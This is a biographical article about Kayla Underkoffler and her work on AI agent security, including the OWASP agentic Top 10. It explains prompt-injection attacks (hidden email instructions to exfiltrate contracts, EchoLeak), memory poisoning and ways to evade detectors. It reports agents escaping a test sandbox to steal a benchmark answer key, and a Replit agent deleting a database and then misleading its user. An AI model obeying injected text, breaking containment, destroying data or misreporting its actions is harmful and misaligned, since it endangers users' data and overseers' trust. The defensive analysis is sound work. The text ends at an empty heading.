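# Kayla Underkoffler: career and work on the security of AI agents

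## From the Marine Corps to AI agent security

Kayla Underkoffler is an American security practitioner who works on the security of AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that plan steps, use tools and data, and act for a person or an organisation. She is a director at Zenity, a company that sells security software for such agents. She is best known for her part in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of the main risks of AI agents. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community that publishes free security guidance, released the list in December 2025. Underkoffler led the drafting of its first entry, Agent Goal Hijack, and slides by her OWASP colleague Sotiropoulos show her in the core team of the Agentic Security Initiative, the group behind the list. She was previously in a military band, then worked at Disney's theme parks and at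 a company that connects hackers with firms that pay for their findings.

### From music to the vulnerability scanner

Underkoffler grew up on the West Coast and first saw Washington in middle school, on a trip with a youth organisation, as she recalls in Zenity's *Bridging Innovation and Policy*. She did not return until the Marine Corps stationed her at Quantico, Virginia. She enlisted because of music and, according to Dark Reading's author profile, *Kayla Underkoffler*, served four years in the Quantico Marine Corps Band. The fullest account of her move from there into security is the one she gave Briones in *Hack My Career*, a series of staff profiles on the website of her later employer, HackerOne.

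After the Marines she started a degree in business management, but found that it taught the theory of what she had already been doing every day as a leader of Marines. She wanted a new challenge and better job prospects, so she switched to management information systems, the study of how organisations build and run their computer systems, with a minor in cybersecurity. According to *Securing the Financial Sector One Ethical Hack at a Time*, from the payments industry podcast PayPod, she studied at the University of Tampa and later earned an MBA from the University of Maryland. One summer she interned on the security team of a manufacturer in Pennsylvania. Towards the end of her studies she took a second internship, at a non-profit technology hub for Special Operations Command in Tampa, which became her first full-time civilian job. She could have moved from there to a government post, but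 went to Disney instead.

Disney hired Underkoffler as a security engineer for its theme parks and resorts. She worked in security operations, at first in a support role that few people outside the team noticed. Then her manager "voluntold" her to take over vulnerability scanning.

A vulnerability scanner is a program that sends a series of requests to each machine on a network, infers from the replies which software and version it is running, and checks these against a catalogue of known flaws. It then produces a list of things to repair. Both the requests and the list can cause friction. Machines do not normally receive such requests, and an old or delicate one may freeze, so a scan can itself cause an outage. The list goes to people who did not ask for it and who may have to take a system down to patch it, while the person who ran the scan moves on to the next machine.

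Underkoffler told Briones that whenever something broke, "all fingers pointed to the vulnerability scanner first and foremost", and that whenever a security incident threatened, people first asked when the last scan had been. She described herself to PayPod as "the one everyone hated to interact with", but granted that she had the easier half of the job, since she did not have to fix what she found. She was afraid of breaking something and costing the company real money, so she learned the tool thoroughly. By her own account, her colleagues' aversion turned to trust over time.

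By the time she recorded the podcast episode *Marine Corps Musician to Disney Cybersecurity Pro* with Bautista in those years, Underkoffler was a Senior Security Specialist and was already telling her story to encourage people without a "hacker" background. She later told Briones that security needs generalists who can explain technical material to everyone else as much as it needs lifelong specialists.

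### HackerOne and the Internet Bug Bounty

HackerOne runs a platform where organisations invite outside researchers, or "ethical hackers", to look for flaws in their systems. Organisations pay for each valid flaw reported through a bug bounty programme, but usually pay little or nothing for reports made through a vulnerability disclosure programme. According to PayPod, Underkoffler had been at HackerOne for more than three years by 2023, which suggests she joined in about 2020. She was senior security technologist, then lead security technologist, and much of her work was public, in the form of articles, interviews and, increasingly, policy work.

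She also led the team for the Internet Bug Bounty, which pooled money from companies that depended on the same open-source code. Anyone may use such code, and volunteers often maintain it. A bank can pay people to find flaws in its own app, but no single company feels responsible for the open-source components inside it. When a researcher reported a flaw in a participating project and the maintainers repaired it, both received money from the pool. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, which quotes a report by InfoWorld, the programme had run since 2012 and had awarded more than $1.5 million. Finding flaws accounted for 80 per cent of the payouts and fixing them for 20 per cent.

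Underkoffler made the case for this arrangement in 2023, in ASIS International's *Securing the Future of Open Source in the Software Supply Chain*. The average application, she wrote, uses 528 open-source components, and people wrongly assume that thousands of experts review each new release. A niche project with no rich sponsor may have no reviewers. She wanted companies to set aside money and developers' time for the code they rely on, and to split bounties between finder and maintainer so that the volunteer who makes the repair is also paid. She also favoured consolidation into fewer, broader libraries, but did not discuss the drawback that a single bad library would then affect more systems.

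The next spring, Singh and Underkoffler described a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux, in *XZ Utils CVE-2024-3094*. The backdoor's author had contributed to the project for two years and become a maintainer before hiding it in test files. Andres Freund, a developer, found it only because remote logins had become oddly slow. Singh and Underkoffler called this a people problem. They again recommended giving open source projects money and staff time, and invited readers to join the Internet Bug Bounty. Paying people to spend more time examining the code might well have helped, but it would not have shown the maintainers whom to trust, a problem that Singh and Underkoffler concede has no simple solution.

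In the PayPod interview, she extended her case for outside hackers to AI. She said people were building new AI products every second, often without security in mind, and that the industry should learn from its past mistakes and bring hackers in early. She cited a HackerOne survey in which 61 per cent of the company's hackers said they would use and develop generative AI tools to find flaws, and 62 per cent planned to specialise in OWASP's Top 10 for large language models, which preceded a related list she later helped to write.

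In spring 2026, after Underkoffler had left, HackerOne paused new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, the fund she had run. According to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026), AI tools had sped up the reporting of flaws so much that the recipients could no longer sort through the reports and fix the flaws. Node.js, a volunteer project whose bounties had come from the fund since 2016, had no budget of its own and had to pause them too. The fund had put four-fifths of its money into finding flaws. The pause supports what Underkoffler told PayPod in 2023, that repairing them is one of the hardest tasks in security.

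### The move to Zenity

In May 2024 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles procurement for the US government, appointed Underkoffler to its Federal Secure Cloud Advisory Committee. The committee's fifteen members advise FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies. She filled a vacant seat for a term ending on 14 May 2025 and represented the viewpoint of a business that provides cloud services. According to a HackerOne press release (2024), her first public meeting was on 20 May.

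That release is also the last firm date for her at HackerOne. By June 2025, more than a year later, she was at Zenity, where she wrote *AI Agents Take DC* about that month's events in Washington. The best clue to when she moved is a March 2026 post on Zenity's blog, in which she looks back on "the past year and a half" of events and the talk there about AI agents. That period began around the autumn of 2024, when she may have joined Zenity or may only have started going to the events. It is also unclear whether she kept the committee seat after changing employers.

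Her earliest known title at Zenity is lead security engineer in the office of the chief technology officer. One version of Zenity's *Kayla Underkoffler*, her author page, still has it above a list of posts that runs to the release of the agentic Top 10 in December 2025. The page was out of date by then, because Zenity's programme for an OWASP conference calls her Director of AI Security for a talk on 7 November 2025. (The talk was about citizen developers, employees who are not professional programmers and who build software with simple visual tools.)

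By the following spring, her job title included the word "policy", though sources word it differently. Zenity's *From RSA to Reality*, the page for a webinar on 2 April 2026, lists her as "Director of AI Security Policy & Advocacy". Infosecurity Magazine's *Kayla Underkoffler* has "Director of AI Security and Policy Advocacy", which would mean she directs AI security as well as advocacy. Zenity's version is more likely to be correct, and it is her latest title on record as of December 2026. In March 2026 she was also a finalist for SC Media's Security Executive of the Year award but did not win.

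### Agents and prompt injection

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in a program that gives it a goal and tools, such as a mailbox, a database or a web browser, and runs it in a loop. The model writes the next step, the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or somebody intervenes. When a user asks about an unpaid invoice, a chatbot will draft a reminder, while an agent will also look up the customer and send the reminder.

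Prompt injection is possible because the developer's rules, the user's request and the body of an email that the agent has just opened all reach the model as text, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell which parts carry authority. An attacker who can add words to that text can try to pass them off as orders. The injection is direct if the attacker types them into the chat box and indirect if they are in content that the model fetches. For example, a supplier's email might contain an instruction, in white type on a white background, to search the mailbox for contracts and forward them to an outside address. An employee who asked for a summary of the morning's messages would see nothing odd. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, and the models usually do, but an attacker can send a thousand emails and needs only one to work.

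With a chatbot, a successful injection usually yields a bad answer, which a person may still catch. With an agent, it can lead to the theft of documents such as contracts. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication "the lethal trifecta". His essay on the subject is among the references for SE Radio's *Max Corbridge on Securing AI Agents* (2026). Removing any one of the three closes this route to theft, though an agent that cannot send anything out might still delete files. But a useful office assistant usually has all three.

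An agent can also do harm without an attacker. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answer key to a cybersecurity benchmark (Gordon, 2026, *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity’s $125 million Norwest-led round*). Gordon mentions no injected instructions.

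The damage an agent can do depends on what it can log in to. Security teams use the term non-human identity for an account, token or key that belongs to software rather than a person. Underkoffler counts agents among these identities, but notes in her *Bridging Innovation and Policy* post that agents often assume the identity of the human user. Such an agent can reach whatever the user can, and a theft committed through it may well be recorded under the user's name.

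### What Zenity sells

Ben Kliger and Michael Bargury founded Zenity in 2021, according to CTech. Kliger, the chief executive, had served in Unit 8200 of Israeli military intelligence and then spent nearly six years at Microsoft, he told Pulse 2.0's *Zenity*. The company started with security for low-code development, the visual tools that citizen developers use, and did not turn to AI assistants until November 2023, according to the timeline on its site. This was a small step, since citizen developers now build agents on similar platforms.

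The product monitors what an agent does while it is running and can block or alter an action that departs from the agent's purpose. Gordon writes that most earlier AI security screened the user's request or audited the model's output afterwards. Zenity also has a research arm, Zenity Labs, which publishes attacks on other companies' products. One of its best-known disclosures, AgentFlayer of August 2025, showed how to take over agents without any clicks from the victim.

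On 3 August 2026 Zenity announced a $125 million funding round led by the investment firm Norwest. Zenity (2026) names funds of SoftBank, Hitachi and LG among the new investors. Zenity's job advertisement *CTO Office Team Member* puts total funding at more than $180 million. The company then had 230 employees, with research in Tel Aviv and operations in New York, and focused on regulated industries such as finance and health care. Kliger would not tell Gordon what the company was worth or whether it made a profit.

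Zenity therefore has a stake in what Underkoffler says in public. In Zenity's *Securing Agentic AI and Citizen Development Starts with Policy and Standards*, she argues that organisations must monitor agents continuously, potentially more rigorously than they monitor people. Zenity sells such monitoring, and a standard that required it would enlarge the company's market. She may still be right, since no check on the employee's request would have caught the white line in the supplier's email. Zenity has also hired other people to work on policy and standards. Taylor Roberts, once Intel's global director of security and trust policy, is its Principal of AI Security Policy, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Taylor Roberts*. Kyriakos Lambros is a Director of AI Standards and Governance at Zenity and belongs to the core team of OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, according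 to the speaker biography *Kyriakos Lambros*. Sotiropoulos's slides list nine people in that team, including both Lambros and Underkoffler.

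## The OWASP Top 10 and the Agent Goal Hijack entry

OWASP announced the Agentic Security Initiative in December 2024 as part of its GenAI Security Project, which already published a Top 10 for applications built on large language models. One entry in that list, excessive agency, covered models with more power to act than their task requires. By then developers were giving models memory, planning and a choice of tools, and Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario recall in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that they felt they had to go deeper. OWASP said in the announcement that it planned to release a threat model and a guide to securing agents in February 2025, and the Top 10 for agentic applications grew out of that work.

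John Sotiropoulos and Ron F. Del Rosario led the initiative while the list was being developed, and both were on its core team of nine. Sotiropoulos chaired the Top 10, and Keren Katz, also on the core team, co-led it. Each risk had an entry lead, or in at least one case two, to coordinate the drafting, and an expert review board of eleven gave feedback. The initiative's leadership seems to have changed since. By mid-2026, OWASP's *Agentic Security Initiative* listed Sonu Kumar and Del Rosario as leaders, while a conference biography, CyberRisk Alliance's *Evgeniy Kokuykin*, lists Kokuykin, another core team member, as co-lead.

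According to OWASP, the group presented a public draft in 2025 at simultaneous events in London, Athens, Las Vegas and other cities. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) lists the US standards institute NIST, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, Airbus and JPMorgan among the organisations the group consulted. Estimates of the number of contributors range from "over 100" in the press release to "hundreds" in the leaders' own post. OWASP published the 57-page document on 9 December 2025 and launched it in London the next day.

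### What Underkoffler did

Underkoffler is one of seven workstream leads in OWASP's Agentic AI Security Initiative. The core team consists of these seven leads plus Sotiropoulos and Del Rosario. She does not head the initiative and did not lead the Top 10 as a whole.

In *The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a post on the release for her employer, Zenity, Underkoffler describes herself as a core contributor and as entry lead for ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, a section she calls "near and dear to my heart". Modalavalasa (2025), chief architect at Straiker, another company that sells security for agents, gives her the same role in *OWASP Just Released Its First Top 10 for Agentic AI*.

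The profile in Infosecurity Magazine goes further and credits her with helping to define "multiple risk categories". That may be loosely true, since members of a small team presumably comment on each other's drafts. But ASI01 is the only entry that either she or Modalavalasa connects with her name, so it is safer to credit her with only that one. There is no sign that she wrote the initiative's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* (June 2026). Zenity's *AMA Webinar*, a question-and-answer session with the people who wrote the report, lists Katz, Rock Lambros, Ariel Fogel and Kokuykin. Zenity would have had good reason to include her if she had been a main author.

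### What the entry covers

OWASP defines Agent Goal Hijack as the manipulation of "an agent's objectives, task selection, or decision pathways". The wording comes from Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a walkthrough of the list by Chris Hughes, who sat on the review board. An attacker can do this with a typed prompt, a misleading tool result, a doctored file, a forged message from another agent or false data in a source the agent consults. In typical scenarios, someone hides an instruction in a web page, document or calendar invitation that an agent later reads.

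Prompt injection is one technique for hijacking an agent's goal. Rebholz (2025), in *Breakdown of the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduces the entry as "our good ol' friend Prompt Injection", which is mostly right because most known cases are injections. Either can occur without the other, though. Somebody who tricks a shop's chatbot into writing a rude poem has injected a prompt, but the chatbot has no real-world task to divert. A supplier who plants a false stock level in a database may get a purchasing agent to order from the wrong firm. The database contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions would miss the attack.

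The team seems to have settled on the word "goal" late. OWASP (2025) still called the entry "Agent Behavior Hijacking" in its press release for the launch, and an overview graphic in Sotiropoulos's January slides also has the older name. "Goal" is narrower than "behaviour", which would have covered nearly everything else on the list. The drawback for defenders is that they have to infer an agent's goal, whereas they can see its behaviour in a log.

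The other nine entries are tool misuse (ASI02), identity and privilege abuse (ASI03), supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04), unexpected code execution (ASI05), memory and context poisoning (ASI06), insecure communication between agents (ASI07), cascading failures (ASI08), exploitation of people's trust in agents (ASI09) and rogue agents (ASI10). Three of these are easy to confuse with goal hijack.

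Tool misuse means that an agent uses a tool it is allowed to use in an unsafe way, which can happen without any change to its task. In an example from Sotiropoulos's slides, a tool accepts requests to clean out old items, and a crafted input leads the agent to count valid records as old and delete them while its task remains cleanup. Tool misuse can also follow from an ambiguous instruction, with no attacker involved.

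In memory and context poisoning, an attacker corrupts information that an agent stores for later use. One example in the slides is an attack on Google's Gemini, in which planted text entered the assistant's long-term memory and distorted its answers weeks afterwards. Unlike a goal hijack, which can end within a single task, poisoned memory persists after the conversation that introduced it.

A rogue agent departs from its purpose and keeps acting on its own, because somebody compromised it or because its behaviour drifted. The standard example is a coding agent from the software company Replit. Without being hijacked, it generated a maintenance task that nobody had asked for, deleted a user's production database and then gave misleading answers about it.

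A single attack often falls under several entries. Modalavalasa describes a chain in which a hijacked goal leads to tool misuse, the misuse causes failures in other agents, and the people in charge miss it all because they trust the agent's confident report. Two analysts could easily classify the same attack under different entries, so the list is more useful as a checklist for designers than as a set of categories for counting incidents.

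For ASI01, OWASP recommends treating all natural-language input as untrusted, giving agents and tools as few privileges as possible, and checking the intent of both user and agent before any high-impact action. LatticeFlow's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10*, a vendor framework derived from the list, restates the entry as four controls. Two of them are not in Hughes's summary. One locks the agent's standing instructions so that nobody can change its goals without human approval, and the other records the agent's normal behavior and raises an alert when the agent departs from it.

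LatticeFlow has also written tests for agents built on Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents platform, which show how much a control's strength depends on what enforces it. One test checks whether the agent's standing instructions tell it to be wary of untrusted input. Such an instruction gives the model more text to weigh against the attacker's text. A second test looks for a filter on what tools return to the agent. According to LatticeFlow, the platform does not support adding one, so every agent on it fails this test. The test for human approval checks whether the application actually stops and waits for a person before a risky action.

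### EchoLeak

Sotiropoulos and his co-leads name EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as the case behind ASI01. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* gives EchoLeak's number in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711.

The attacker sent a single email with hidden instructions to an employee of the target company. The employee did not have to open it. Copilot searches a user's mail and files for material that may help with a request, and it found the email during a routine search, as Galileo's *OWASP ASI01* describes. Copilot then followed the instructions and sent confidential files and chat logs to the attacker.

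In a variant in Sotiropoulos's slides, a user asks an agent to summarise an email thread, and the agent goes on to collect earlier messages and attachments and send them out.

The attacker did not need a password or have to break through a firewall. Copilot read the files with the victim's permissions, so a system that checked every access would have approved them all. Sotiropoulos concludes that such checks still matter but are not enough. He adds privileges designed for agents, content checks, monitoring of use, and separation of duties, so that no single agent can carry out a sensitive process from start to finish.

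### Detecting intent or limiting the agent

In her post, Underkoffler argues that attackers in ASI01 manipulate a model's output to redirect what the agent does. Since agents cannot reliably tell instructions from context, she wants software that analyses intent while the agent is running and blocks the agent when someone is steering it outside its authorised scope. She thinks older controls, such as prompt filters, miss the planning and tool use where the damage happens.

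Such software would sit between the agent and its tools and, before each action, compare what the user asked for with what the agent is about to do. In the EchoLeak variant, the user asks for a summary and the agent is about to send attachments to a stranger, which is a clear mismatch. This check has an advantage over a filter that reads incoming text because it does not depend on how the attacker phrased the email or where it was hidden.

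Most requests are less specific than that one. If an employee tells an agent to "deal with" a supplier's email, the employee could mean replying, paying an invoice or forwarding a contract. The checker's developer has to decide how much latitude to give the agent. The checker is often a language model too, and if it reads the same email as the agent, the attacker can include a passage aimed at the checker as well.

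Researchers who tested injection detectors in 2025 and 2026 broadly found that they stop most attacks resembling known ones but miss many more when the tester can keep rewriting an attack until it works. Most of this testing concerned text filters, so it is weaker evidence against the kind of check Underkoffler has in mind. But an attacker can also probe an intent checker by trial and error, and there is little reason to expect it to be immune.

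Even a very good detector makes many mistakes at scale. If it catches 99 of every 100 malicious emails, an attacker who sends 1,000 still gets about ten past it. If a company's agents take 100,000 harmless actions a day and the detector wrongly stops one in a hundred, someone has 1,000 false alarms to review each day. In Zenity's *Shaping Future AI Security*, the person who led the Top 10, evidently Katz, says from experience that a detector with too much noise exhausts a security team without making it any safer.

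The rival approach is to limit what an agent can do, whatever its goal. The list uses the term "least agency" for this, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving agents only the minimum autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. A company might configure its assistant so that once it has read mail from outside the company, it cannot send anything out until a person approves. Ordinary code enforces the rule, so the text of an email cannot override it. An attacker could still hijack the assistant's goal, but could not make it send the files out without that approval.

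Limits also have drawbacks. An assistant that needs approval for every outgoing message saves its user much less time, and people who approve fifty messages a day will soon stop reading them. Somebody also has to set the limits in advance, usually without knowing enough about what the agent will need, and is tempted to set them wide. Limits don't prevent harm that falls within them, either. An agent allowed to pay suppliers can pay the wrong one, and only a check on that particular payment would catch it.

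Ideally, data on real attacks would settle this, and OWASP has some. In August 2026 it published a new edition of its Top 10 for language models, with updated rankings and links to the agentic list. OWASP (2026) reports that the edition draws on "thousands of real-world AI security incidents". These are good evidence of which attacks occur, but comparing defences would require knowing which defences each victim had and how they failed, and victims rarely publish that. *Shaping Future AI Security* also reports that its author has seen thousands of incidents at companies, and predicts that most will never become public. Outsiders therefore have to rely on experts' accounts of what those cases had in common.

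Present evidence favors first limiting what an agent can do, at least where a mistake would be hard to undo, and then using intent checks to catch what goes wrong within those limits. OWASP's recommendations for ASI01 include both. Underkoffler's post also includes both, but it puts the limits under other entries, with least privilege under ASI03 and sandboxes, closed environments where code can do little damage, under ASI05. Under ASI01 she mentions only intent analysis and guardrails. She had just a few lines for each entry, but what she kept is also what her employer sells, and a few paragraphs later she promotes Zenity's "intent-based engine" by name. The OWASP document is a better source of advice on goal hijack because it is broader than her summary.

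### Her talks and Zenity's share in the work

Underkoffler was speaking at OWASP events before the list came out. According to Zenity's programme, her November 2025 talk, "Ultimate Build Power, Itty Bitty Security Controls", presented a separate OWASP Top 10 on the risks citizen developers create.

The London launch was held on the afternoon of 10 December at a Docklands hotel, a few minutes from the Black Hat Europe security conference. About 400 people came, according to OWASP's *GenAI Security Agentic Security Summit, Europe*. Scott Clinton, co-chair of the GenAI Security Project, was to present the list with Sotiropoulos and Katz. Underkoffler's session covered the real-world incidents behind the list. Her talk was probably one of the short contributor talks listed in the programme, OWASP's *GenAI Security Project, Agentic AI Summit, Europe*.

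Modalavalasa, who was there, was pleased that she included an article by Straiker's own researchers on stealing data through agents without a click from the victim. "Incident" evidently has a broad meaning here, covering attacks that security companies have worked out and published as well as attacks that cost somebody money. Published research is good evidence that an attack is possible, but not of how often criminals use it.

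On 28 January 2026 she moderated *Ask Me Anything*, a webinar about the list hosted by her employer, Zenity. The panelists were Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder and a member of the review board; Steve Wilson of the security company Exabeam, who founded the GenAI Security Project; and Hughes, by then Zenity's vice president of security strategy.

Zenity had only a small part in the Top 10 while the group was writing it. Of the twenty people in the core team and on the review board, only Underkoffler and Bargury appear to have been at Zenity then. OWASP's press release for the launch lists Katz at the security company Tenable, Hughes as head of the consultancy Aquia and Lambros as head of his own firm, RockCyber. The review board also included people with no evident tie to Zenity, among them Apostol Vassilev of NIST, Pete Bryan and Dan Jones of Microsoft, and Josh Collyer and Vasilios Mavroudis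 of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI.

Zenity then hired three more of the twenty, bringing its total to five. Hughes had joined by late January, and Katz and Lambros followed at some point in 2026. Lambros also co-leads OWASP's Top 10 for language models, according to NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*. None of this casts doubt on the 2025 text, but it would matter more for a second edition, especially if the drafters had to weigh intent analysis against hard limits.

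## Her advice to companies that use AI agents

Underkoffler gives her advice to companies in four posts on Zenity's blog. She has also spoken on the subject to financial firms in a Zenity webinar, *Building, Governing, and Scaling AI Agents Across the Microsoft Ecosystem*. Two of the posts contain most of the practical steps: *AI Agents Take DC*, which Zenity (2025) published in June 2025, and *Your AI Agent Inventory Is Incomplete*, which the archive SecuritySenses dates to May 2026. She doesn't put the steps in a single sequence, but they fit together fairly easily.

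### The programme

Underkoffler advises companies to start by finding every agent they have, including those nobody approved. Employees build agents with tools such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio, developers write their own and run them in the company's cloud, and suppliers add agents, sometimes switched on by default, to software the company already uses. Most can be traced, because connecting an agent to Slack or Google Drive creates a credential, often an OAuth token, which lets one program access another without a password. The security team can list those tokens and ask about any it does not recognise. Underkoffler wants companies to scan continuously and to log each new agent automatically, with its function, its model and the systems it connects to.

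The team then sorts what it has found into known agents that comply with policy, known agents whose permissions or settings deviate from it, and unknown agents that never had a security review. To do this, the company also needs a written policy on what agents may do, which data they may access and what the business expects to gain. Underkoffler writes that each group needs a different response but does not describe the responses. Presumably the team leaves the compliant agents running, corrects the deviating ones, and reviews or switches off the unknown ones.

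Next, Underkoffler advises giving every agent a named owner on the business side, who can say what it is for and whether anyone still needs it. She describes an agent that a developer built as a trial six months ago. It is still running, still has its access, and probably has no recorded owner. Naming an owner needs no new spending. Cutting excess permissions may not either, since teams often find overpowered accounts and shared credentials during an inventory that they can fix with their existing tools.

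Secure defaults are templates and guidelines that give builders safe settings. Employees then cannot share an agent with the whole company just by forgetting to restrict it. Finally, the company logs what each agent does and looks for unusual behaviour, ideally in the same system that collects its other security alerts.

Her four posts omit two common precautions. The first is to deploy agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) recommends in guidance written with foreign agencies. The second is to require human approval for agents' actions. Nearly four in ten organisations do this, according to a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training body, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*. Underkoffler warns about agents that act without human involvement, but does not list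 approval among her steps.

### Why she starts with an inventory

Her reason is that "you can't govern what you can't see." A company can't assign an owner to an agent it doesn't know about, or cut that agent's permissions. In *Bridging Innovation and Policy*, also on Zenity's blog, she writes that most organisations still struggle to create and maintain an inventory of any kind.

A list of agents soon goes out of date, though, when any employee can quickly build a new one, as the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, points out in *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026). The association wants the creation of an agent to trigger a review of its purpose, permissions and ownership. Underkoffler's automatic logging would do part of this, at least on platforms the company controls.

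Security teams have long dealt with "shadow IT", software that employees use without approval. Underkoffler thinks unapproved agents are a different kind of problem. A personal file-sharing account could only transfer files, but an agent can read sensitive data in one system, carry out a transaction in another and start further processes, all in one session.

She somewhat overstates the contrast, because unapproved scripts and automations could already act across several systems, and Zenity was founded to secure roughly that kind of software. But a script follows fixed steps, while an agent may take new instructions from an email it reads, and that difference supports her case better than the number of systems an agent can reach.

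### Citizen developers, layers and insiders

Underkoffler repeatedly makes three arguments, which she lays out together in *Securing Agentic AI and Citizen Development Starts with Policy and Standards*, on Zenity's blog. One is that citizen developers now build many of the agents. They know the work they are automating, which makes the agents useful, but they don't know the common security mistakes. Suppose a payroll clerk connects an agent to the salary database with her own login and shares it with the whole firm. Any colleague can now ask it what the chief executive earns. This requires no attack, and a scanner that looks for flaws in code would find none. Underkoffler mainly recommends secure defaults, and she does not want to ban citizen developers from building agents.

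She also argues that companies may never eliminate prompt injection and so need several layers of defence. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) likewise describes it as a weakness that agents inherit from language models, and gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. If three defences each miss one attack in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If two of them are filters that miss the same attacks, the figure is one in a hundred. Layers therefore work best when they are different kinds of defence, such as a filter on incoming text, a limit on permissions and a log that somebody reads.

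Third, she argues that agents belong in insider threat programmes, which organisations use to detect harm from people who already have legitimate access. An agent often works under its user's identity, so its actions look authorised, as a dishonest employee's do. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, breaches by malicious insiders took an average of 260 days to identify and contain, and cost more than any other type, at $4.92 million. The SANS Institute also likens agents to an over-privileged insider who works at machine speed.

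The existing programmes can't be applied to agents unchanged. They look for signs that make sense in people, such as an employee copying files at three in the morning just after resigning. An agent doesn't resign, and reading a thousand files at that hour may be part of its job. Underkoffler recognises this and asks for new models based on how agents behave. A company would also need to give agents their own identities, or its investigators may question the wrong person.

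### A slow leak of customer records

In the 2026 post, Underkoffler describes an agent with broad access to a company's customer records. An attacker compromises it through prompt injection, and it begins sending the records out in amounts too small to trigger the company's data loss prevention software, which checks outgoing traffic for sensitive material. She gives no numbers, but if the software raised an alarm at 500 records in one transfer, an agent sending 40 an hour would never trigger it and would send 28,800 in 30 days.

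An inventory would not stop this. The agent may well be listed as compliant, because somebody approved its broad access, and its owner would probably notice nothing. Cutting its permissions would help far more. An agent that answers support requests needs only the record of the customer who has written in. If it can read only that record, an attacker who hijacks it can steal only that record. Blocking messages to unfamiliar addresses by default might prevent the leak altogether.

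If the access stays broad and the agent can send data out, monitoring is the step that would catch the leak. An alarm based on volume could miss it, just as the data loss software did. Comparing the number of records opened with the number of requests handled would work better. If an agent handled 200 requests in a day but opened 1,160 records, somebody can ask why it opened the other 960. Even this may fail if the attacker got in before the monitoring began, because the leak would then be part of the baseline for normal behaviour.

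### The numbers in the 2026 post

Several of the figures Underkoffler uses to show the scale of the problem are unreliable. In her summary she writes that Fortune 50 organisations have over 150,000 resources linked to agents or automations, and that non-professionals built 82 per cent of them, which implies about 123,000. But in the body of the post, the 150,000 figure is for financial services and the 82 per cent figure is for pharmaceuticals.

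Zenity's *Securely Unlock Autonomous AI in Financial Services* gives the company's own customer figures, which show further slips in her account. The 82 per cent is the share of people building these systems who are not professional developers, not the share of agents they built. The drug company had 2,000 "agents and apps" shared across the organisation, but she leaves out the apps. The bank or insurer had 150,000 "total resources", some of which may have nothing to do with agents. All three figures are also old, since they already appear in a February 2025 copy of Zenity's home page, *Secure AI Agents Everywhere*.

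Her figure for the cost of a breach is wrong. She cites IBM's 2025 report for the claim that organisations using AI extensively in security had average costs of $4.88 million per breach, but that was the 2024 average for all organisations. The 2025 average was $4.44 million. Organisations using AI extensively in security averaged $3.62 million, against $5.52 million for those using no AI or automation in security. IBM's press release presented this $1.9 million saving as one of the main findings, so her error obscures good news about AI. One chart in the report still uses $4.88 million as its baseline, which may have caused the confusion.

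IBM had a better number for her purpose. Organisations with a lot of shadow AI, meaning AI that employees use without approval, had average breach costs of $4.74 million, while those with little or none averaged $4.07 million. The gap may exist because careless companies have both more shadow AI and worse breaches, and shadow AI includes ordinary chatbots as well as agents. Underkoffler also predicted that costs would climb, and IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average at a record $4.99 million. IBM attributes the rise to detection, escalation and lost business, so the rise is weak evidence about agents.

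The ratio of 144 non-human identities to each human one comes from Entro Security, which sells protection for such identities. Underkoffler gives the ratio correctly but writes that it rose by 44 per cent. The number of non-human identities grew by 44 per cent, according to Cabra (2025) in *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl*. The ratio rose by 56 per cent, from 92 to 1 a year earlier, as Entro's *The NHI & Secrets Risk Report* (2025) confirms. The data come from Entro's customers and include every kind of service account and key, so the ratio does not show how many agents a company has.

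She also cites Entro for the claim that 97 per cent of non-human identities have excessive privileges. That figure comes from an earlier Entro report, which Help Net Security's *The proliferation of non-human identities* summarises. In the later study, Cabra counts nearly 9 per cent of non-human identities in Amazon's cloud as having more access than they use. The two studies probably define excess differently, and Cabra expects companies that aren't Entro customers to do worse. The gap still matters to anyone following Underkoffler's advice, because it determines whether a security team has a manageable list of accounts to fix or has to redo nearly all of them.

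Almost every figure in the post comes from a company that sells security products or from research that such a company paid for. Even the Cloud Security Alliance's finding that more than 16 per cent of organisations do not track new AI identities comes from a survey sponsored by the vendor Oasis Security. The case for an inventory does not depend on these figures, but a security chief who took them to the board, as Underkoffler encourages, could be embarrassed.

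### How common unapproved agents are

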